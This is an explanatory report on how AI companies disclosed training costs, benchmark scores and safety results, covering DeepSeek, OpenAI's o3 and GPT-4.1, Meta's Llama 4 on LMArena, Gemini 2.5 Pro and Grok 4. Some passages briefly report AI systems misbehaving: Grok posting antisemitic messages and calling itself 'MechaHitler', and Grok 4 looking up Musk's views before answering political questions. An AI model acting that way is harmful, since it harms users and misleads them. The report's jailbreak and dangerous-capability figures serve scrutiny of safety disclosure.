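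It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's roughly $6 million with the cost of another model's final training run than with $500 billion. At a dollar per chip-hour, the leaked figures for GPT-4 imply a cost of about $57 million, ten times DeepSeek's figure. Nover cited a similar comparison from the New York Times, which had put Meta's spending on its model at about ten times DeepSeek's. Training a model for a tenth of a rival's cost is still a striking result, though part of the gap with GPT-4 reflects the nearly two years of general progress between the models.

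DeepSeek's report included the caveat, so much of the omission happened when others repeated the figure. The dollar figure isn't in the report's abstract, and where it does appear, the caveat is within a few lines. Some journalists did report the caveat. NBC New York called it "a clear caveat" and quoted it. Stuff (2025), a South African technology site, told readers that the cost didn't include hiring the team, doing the research or collecting data, but still thought $6 million was impressively small. The financial information company S&P Global also noted that the figure covered only the final run.

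DeepSeek does bear some responsibility, because it meant readers to notice how cheap the model was to train. It wrote that its "total training costs" were "only" $5.576 million, and the abstract said that V3 needed just 2.788 million GPU-hours for its "full training", with no caveat there.

Later accounts even got the source of the number wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, describes an AI fact-checker assessing a sentence about V3's cost. The fact-checker correctly rejected the sentence for giving a thousand times too many GPU-hours, but it also called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek had not reported. The figure is in DeepSeek's own table. The human reviewer marked the fact-checker's verdict as right.

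### Nvidia's fall on 27 January

That Monday, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, erasing about $589 billion of its market value. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* cited Forbes as calling this the largest one-day loss for any company in history. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%.

The $6 million figure alone doesn't explain why Nvidia's shares fell that day, because the V3 report had been public for about a month. The New York Sun thought the figure had caught everybody's attention, and it might have worried shareholders. If a company can train a leading model with so few chips, its rivals may buy fewer. But R1, its price and the app's sudden popularity were more recent. DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Customers could see this difference regardless of what the training had cost.

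Analysts quoted in The Washington Post's *China’s DeepSeek AI App Sends U.S. Tech Stocks Reeling* (2025) saw existing anxiety about whether the huge spending on AI was justified. Bloomberg Government's *All About DeepSeek and Its Lower-Cost AI Model* (2025) described snowballing hype and investors starting to work out what it meant for American companies. Confino reported that some on Wall Street thought the market had overreacted. Nobody can say how far Nvidia's shares would have fallen if every article had carried the caveat. A reader who understood exactly what the $5.6 million covered could still have concluded that the world would need fewer chips.

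### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

On 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's spending in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article in SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that had published the leaked GPT-4 figures. They compared treating the $6 million as the total cost to mistaking one item on a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They estimated its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them, and believed that it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

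DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies use them for trading, serving customers, research and training. The $1.6 billion therefore covers more than the cost of V3, or even of DeepSeek's research. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip market. It put part of the article behind a paywall and referred readers who wanted more detail to its own model of chip supply. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can check them far less easily than DeepSeek's GPU-hours.

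Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150. If each employee cost the company $100,000 a year, a hypothetical and probably low figure, the annual wage bill would be $15 million, nearly three times the cost of the training run. They also wrote that a team spent several months developing one of V3's main techniques for saving memory.

Some outlets then made the opposite mistake, treating everything DeepSeek and its parent had spent on servers as the cost of training a single model. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, put the server spending at $1.3 billion and presented it as the true cost of training DeepSeek's model. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions* accused the company of deception. OpenAI had not published a training cost for GPT-4, so there was no company figure for outlets to misquote.

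### R1's own price, eight months later

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed *Nature* version of its paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 each. About two thirds of that was for R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason almost entirely by trial and error. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 more to train R1, and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training examples for R1. The paper's cost table omits DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, which used a different type of chip.

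If DeepSeek's numbers are right, R1's training used 512 chips, only a quarter of the number the company had already reported for V3. That contradicts Patel and colleagues, who had claimed that DeepSeek left the computing figure out of the January paper on R1 because it would show that the company had more chips than people thought. Epoch AI had guessed that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, more than three times the disclosed cost, though it warned that its guess could be wrong in either direction.

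The $294,000 covers only the step from V3's base model to R1. Together the two models cost about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's method. Scientific American explained this in its article, but wrote under the headline that DeepSeek had made its "market-shaking LLM for $300,000". Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) treated the new figure as a correction of the old one rather than an addition to it. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. Journalists had reported V3's cost as R1's in January, but some of them left it out in September.

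DeepSeek also wrote in the supplement that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no text deliberately generated by AI. But it had noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This matters for the cost because copying a rival's model can be a cheap way to catch up. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had used some of OpenAI's output. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of DeepSeek's denial, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples.

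Outsiders can't settle the question without the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying elsewhere that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements. That could be consistent with "web pages and e-books" if, for example, the suppliers provided e-books or DeepSeek used their data for other models.

### No price for V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) described V3 and R1 as having reached the frontier on a "relatively tiny budget". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, which translates Chinese reporting, describes a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 and a move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, which delayed V4. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that training had been unstable. Returning to an earlier point helped only temporarily, but DeepSeek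 then found two techniques that kept training stable.

Unlike the V3 report, the V4 report has no table of costs in its introduction, and its account of pre-training gives neither GPU-hours nor a price. DeepSeek published the number of active parameters in the larger version (49 billion) and the number of training tokens (33 trillion), which imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times V3's. On H800s at V3's pace, that would take about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million at $2 an hour. But DeepSeek said it used Huawei's chips to train V4, so V3's pace and the $2 price may not apply.

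## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: scores from versions the public did not get

Anyone who doubted DeepSeek's test results could download V3 and repeat the tests. That check works only if the company releases the model it tested. OpenAI and Meta both published high scores for one version of a model and released a different version to the public. OpenAI announced its scores for o3 four months before it released a model of that name, while Meta announced and released Llama 4 on the same day.

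Newer models have long since overtaken o3 and Llama 4. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and either 63% or 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI, depending on the tools it had. o3 had become famous for its scores on earlier versions of those two benchmarks.

### The December announcement

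OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1, on 20 December 2024. The software developer Simon Willison noted in his live blog of the broadcast that the company offered early access only to researchers who wanted to help test the model's safety.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI had launched the month before. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the best earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI ran the test itself and reported a score of 25.2% for o3, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Candid.Technology later quoted Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, as saying that o3 had passed 25% “in aggressive test-time compute settings”. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions.

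Even Epoch AI didn't know how aggressive the settings were. Glazer, its lead mathematician, guessed that OpenAI had used some combination of extreme computation, tools, extra software and majority voting among many answers. The famous score for o3 was at least 25%, but Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had also contained a score of 10% or less.

ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The foundation used two amounts of computation, at OpenAI's direction, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the conditions for both.

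| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens generated | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost of the whole test | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

*ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates, which now assume $80 per million tokens, the price of a later product, o3-pro.*

Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both columns. The extra money therefore paid for more attempts at each puzzle, not longer reasoning in each attempt. A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5. ARC Prize accepted only the 75.7% score for its public leaderboard, because the more expensive test exceeded its $10,000 spending limit.

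ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Those are separate from the 100 test puzzles, so this was not contamination, but practice on similar puzzles may have helped. ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much difference the practice made. OpenAI told its audience far less about the FrontierMath score.

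### The released o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). On 22 April, ARC Prize published *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which reported scores of 41% at the model's low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. Unlike that version, it could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers also couldn't buy as much computation per question as OpenAI had used in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the company said the new model was also smaller. OpenAI had not trained the released version directly on ARC puzzles.

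ARC Prize tested both models on the same private ARC-AGI test set, so the choice of questions can't explain the drop. Computation explains some of it. In December, taking about 170 times as many samples raised the earlier model's score by 12 points. But even with six samples, that model scored 75.7%, well above the released model's 53%. At the medium setting, the released model returned no answer to seven puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, but solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. Most of this gap probably came from the change of model, including the loss of the ARC training, though nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of losing that training from the effect of the other changes. The settings also don't match exactly, because "low" referred to the number of samples in December and to how long the model reasons in April.

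ARC Prize also tested o3 at the high reasoning setting, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got about 30 of those right (82%). Depending on the missing 63, the full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The puzzles it answered first also tended to be easier, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and asked people not to report it.

OpenAI ran its FrontierMath test without Epoch AI's involvement, and the model, the computation and the questions all differed from those in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. It also suggests that OpenAI may have used more computation or better software around the model.

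The new questions cannot explain the whole gap between 25% and 10% if the later set kept all the older problems except ten that Epoch AI had made public. The released o3's score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were to older problems, and o3 would have solved the ten public ones as well, it would have scored 39 out of 180 on OpenAI's set, or 22%. The real effect of the change was presumably much smaller.

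The low score in OpenAI's own announcement is the best clue to the rest. The December model apparently got 10% or less under some less generous conditions, about the same as the released model four months later. If so, computation and other settings could account for nearly all of the gap on FrontierMath, whereas on ARC-AGI the change of model seems to have mattered more. Results for the smaller o3-mini also support this explanation. OpenAI had announced a score of at least 25% for it, and Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from o3-mini. He had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring test and found that it was extremely long, contained objections to its own steps, and caught its own mistakes quite well.

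In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. The errors may therefore have lowered both of o3's scores, but they don't explain why the two scores differed.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

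FrontierMath was valuable because its problems were secret. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them under confidentiality agreements, with instructions not to email them or work on them in shared online documents. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems.

On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch AI posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper that acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Epoch AI did not alert the contributors, and the matter got little attention until January 2025, when an Epoch AI contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor complained that many contributors had not known who was paying, and also reported hearing second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

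Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed this in a reply to the post and apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had “a large fraction” of the problems and solutions and had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them. He added that Epoch AI had a holdout set, problems kept back from OpenAI so that Epoch AI could check OpenAI's scores independently. Glazer then wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing that set. He personally believed OpenAI's 25% score, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test.

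The fullest account is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before it launched the benchmark in November, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them systematically.

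OpenAI was much less forthcoming. Meyer (2025) asked the company whether it had used its access in training o3, but it had not answered before publication of *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who thought OpenAI had staged the presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as “strongly held out”, meaning that it was not used in training.

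That could be true and still leave OpenAI with an advantage. Several people who replied to the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with the answers can test every trial version of a model and keep whichever changes raise the score. The company would then be using the benchmark to build the model, even without training it on any solutions. Other companies could not do this because they did not have the problems. Outsiders have no evidence that OpenAI did it either. The released model's 10% score doesn't settle the question, because that model also came from a company with access. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access near the top of its FrontierMath pages, before the scores.

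### Meta's experimental Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's value for money, “with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena”. A few lines later, it invited readers to download Maverick. Meta did not say that the experimental version was unavailable to download, or explain how it differed from the released one.

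LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives it 76%. LMArena's software finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It can therefore compare models that have never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the ratings put A 200 points above C and predict that A would win 76% of their contests.

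People vote for the answer they prefer, and they can prefer a worse answer because it is friendlier or better laid out. Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on the Arena than elsewhere. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the explanation in Meta's launch post and called the move "sneaky" in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. Meta had given the tested model a second label that described it as optimised for "conversationality", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. When The Verge asked about it, Meta answered that it experimented with many versions.

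The model's full name was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement printed by Gizmodo, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was “a customized model to optimize for human preference”. LMArena also promised to tighten its own rules.

Meta's experimental version ranked second on LMArena, or fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of its answers (The Decoder, 2025). By 12 April, LMArena had tested the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd. The Decoder warned against reading too much into this, because neighbouring models often differ by only a few points and some widely used models ranked surprisingly low. But the drop shows that Meta's headline score was a poor guide to the model it released.

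Some people went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was “simply not true and we would never do that”. He said users were seeing uneven quality because the companies hosting the model needed several days to set it up properly. That may explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but not the Arena score, which came from a different model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had “fudged” the results. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can mislead people by testing a special version without training on the test questions.

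### Choosing the best of many scores

Meta had tried many other versions before it settled on that one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million Arena contests and 243 models from 42 providers. Private tests do not appear in the public data, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests from the website between January and March 2025, asking each model who had made it and then voting for a tie. They counted 27 private Meta models in the month before Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private models. These counts depend on models correctly naming their makers, which they don't always do, and the researchers could not identify 14 of the private models they found.

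LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of these private models. A company could test dozens, release the one that scored highest and never mention the others. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

To see why, take a model with a true rating of 1200, and suppose that each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A company that tests it once will report 1200 on average. If the company enters two identical copies and publishes the better score, it reports 1190 only when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is then

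0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205.

With five copies, it reports 1210 in 31 of 32 cases, and the average rises to about 1209 even though the model has not improved.

Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve, so a very lucky score can be much more than 10 points too high. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score among 10 identical copies will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 20 points.

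Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by secretly entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each trial had only two entries, so the results show that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is.

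LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way, so their scores didn't really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena argued more convincingly that the gain is small, at about 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as people cast new votes on the released model.

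In their summary of findings, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in the main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gain is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on how many versions the company tests, so each estimate implies a standard deviation.

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Multiplier | Implied standard deviation |
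|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 1.87 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 2.25 | 5 |

Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how widely the scores vary. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen their figure arbitrarily. Some of the variation in the researchers' simulation also represents real differences between versions, so a company that picks a higher-scoring version may gain a better model as well as a lucky score. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies suggest a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is closer to LMArena's figure than to either of the others. A gain of 20 points from luck would move a model up a few places on a crowded leaderboard, but it would raise the model's chance of winning a contest only from 50% to about 53%.

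Companies also learn from private testing what Arena voters like. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On 500 difficult questions from the Arena, the version with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time. The version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time, but scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that another AI model had judged these contests, so the result doesn't show how human voters would choose. But the lower knowledge score suggests that the training fitted the model's answers to a particular judge's preferences without making it more knowledgeable.

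Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere, whose research lab led the study, competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings. LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's experimental Maverick, which held second place while the public could download only the other version.

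In its first response, LMArena stressed that only the released model's score appears on the leaderboard. Willison was disappointed and thought this missed the point, because companies could still pick that model from dozens and withhold the other scores. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, with no withdrawals, and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena offered a smaller change. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This addresses the luck in the published score, but readers still wouldn't see how the rejected versions had done.

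### Headlines before and after

Early headlines credited the scores to models that the public would soon be able to use, or already could. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* led with the higher of the two ARC scores, the one that cost too much to qualify for ARC Prize's leaderboard. The full headline of Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* said that the release beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 on LMArena. The article's summary credited the score of 1417 to "the Llama 4 Maverick model", omitting the words "experimental chat version" that Meta had included in its launch post.

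Corrections for Llama 4 came within days because anyone could download Maverick and compare. Corrections for o3 took four months because nobody outside OpenAI could test the model until the company released a version of it. By then some of the coverage had turned mocking. Gülen (2025) compared the two FrontierMath scores in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, and The Decoder called o3 "less AGI than originally measured" (AGI is a common abbreviation for human-level AI). In their headlines, Gizmodo and heise online accused Meta of cheating.

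Some of these corrections repeated the original mistake in reverse. Crouse wrote that o3 had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated, which treats the December and April models as one. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had invented the 25%, when o3 more likely reached it under conditions no customer could buy. The Decoder's article explained that OpenAI had changed the model, but its headline did not mention this. "OpenAI releases a smaller o3 than the one it tested" would have been more accurate, though no journalist could have written it in December.

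## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: models released before their safety documents

OpenAI announced o3's scores months before the public could use the model. By contrast, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, people could use the model and see how it compared with its rivals, but Google published no results on whether it could help with hacking or biological weapons until almost five weeks later. That summer xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 and published nothing on its safety for six weeks. Between those two releases, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card.

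| Model and release date | Safety document | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | First model card, 16 April | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Update with dangerous-capability results, 28 April | 34 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | Model card, dated 20 August | 42 |

Google's full technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June, three months after the release.

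### What Google had promised

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes several voluntary commitments that critics thought Google had broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them. That October, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that asks companies to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised "public transparency" about how it tested for safety and agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in assessing the risks.

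The Seoul text allows a company to withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. Google didn't rely on this exception in its replies to journalists. It told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was “forthcoming”. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise despite publishing late. But by the time the report appeared, many people had been using the model for weeks.

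On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a different explanation, saying the model had no report because it was an “experimental” release. TIME later described Google's approach as releasing such models in a limited way, improving them with users' feedback, and publishing a model card with the finished product. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands “asap”.

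### Two versions of the Gemini card

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), first published on 16 April, had seven pages. It compared the model with five rivals on twelve benchmarks and explained the test settings in some detail. It gave only five safety figures, all from automated tests and relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's text answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Google didn't give the older model's rate, so readers couldn't tell whether violations had fallen from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

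Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results, saying a report on such tests was “coming soon”. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, wrote that the document left out safety test results. It left out the most important ones but included some others.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google had released the model before it finished testing. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished testing but now held back its results until a model was available to everyone. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

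Google published the missing results on 28 April, in an update that TIME reported was 17 pages long. The 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* includes them, along with some results for a newer version of the model. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. On Google's new hacking benchmark, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it planned to test more often and was speeding up its work on safeguards.

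The public therefore used the model for about a month without any way to know that it had reached one of Google's alert thresholds. The later card doesn't show when Google ran the test. Google said its results for the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 would stay below the critical levels. It sets the alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays under them, it expects any model built before the next round of tests to be safe too. By that reasoning, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before testing it for dangerous capabilities.

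The wording of the model cards doesn't settle whether Bankston's suspicion is correct. In April, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations “prior to release” and included the framework tests in the list that followed. The May version drops that phrase and gives the framework tests their own section, which may be ordinary editing.

Google also revised its automated safety tests between the two versions of the model card, and warned that the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones. For the same March model, compared with the same older model, the improvement on text rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the improvement on images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. Someone relying on the April card would have had a much more favorable view of how the model handled images.

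### The letter from parliamentarians

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Its 63 signatories from the British parliament and the devolved legislatures accused the company of “a troubling breach of trust”. They wanted Google to (1) publish a timetable for its future safety reports, (2) name the outside testers of each model, with dates, and (3) accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company labels it.

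The definition of deployment matters because the companies had agreed in Seoul to test their models “before deploying” them. If an experimental release to hundreds of millions of people isn't deployment, a company could postpone the tests as well as the report.

The signatories were less fair about what Google had published, mentioning only a "minimal" card although by August Google had released pages of dangerous-capability results and the full technical report. Their complaint about outside testing was stronger, because Google wrote in the updated card that outsiders had tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not name the testers and reported only its own results.

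Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its models underwent “rigorous safety checks” during development, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. Google then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release, which it had not told Fortune in April. It also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The letter helped bring out new facts, but the two sides still disagreed about whether Google had kept its word.

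### GPT-4.1, “not a frontier model”

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers, a spokesperson said the model would get no system card of its own because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI's own reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. There is also a practical case for exempting lesser models, since a company that releases several a month can't write a long report on each.

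But how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks. Suppose a company decides that any model scoring above 50 on a test of biological knowledge needs extra safeguards. Its old model scored 45 and its new flagship scores 70, so the company adds the safeguards to the flagship and reports on them. It then releases a cheaper model that scores 55. The company doesn't publish a report on this model because it isn't at the frontier, even though it scored above 50.

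OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have held the model back. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had crossed that level.

Some safety scores became public in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported how well the model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It scored 0.96 on prompts collected from people but only 0.23 on an academic test called StrongReject, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. Developers had already been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month and would have found these scores useful in April. The scores did not measure whether the model could help with weapons.

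### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long broadcast, in which Musk called it “better than Ph.D. level”. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself “MechaHitler”. Nobody mentioned this in the broadcast, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted.

xAI published no safety document with the model. It had not joined the White House commitments but had signed the ones in Seoul, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company didn't answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release “reckless”. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that other companies normally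 publish such documents, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek (Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*). Both men worked for competitors, and Barak's own employer had refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. But anyone could check that the document was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

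Users could find some of the faults themselves. For example, they noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question, and xAI explained the cause and changed the model's instructions. But people chatting with Grok 4 would not have discovered the extent of its virology knowledge.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, has seven pages of text and answers part of what Marks had asked. xAI called the model's expert-level biology the “area of highest concern”. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, one version of Grok 4 scored 60% and the other 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they scored 47% and 44%, and experts 38.4%. xAI used only the questions without images and didn't say whether the experts' scores covered the same questions, so the true lead may be larger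 or smaller.

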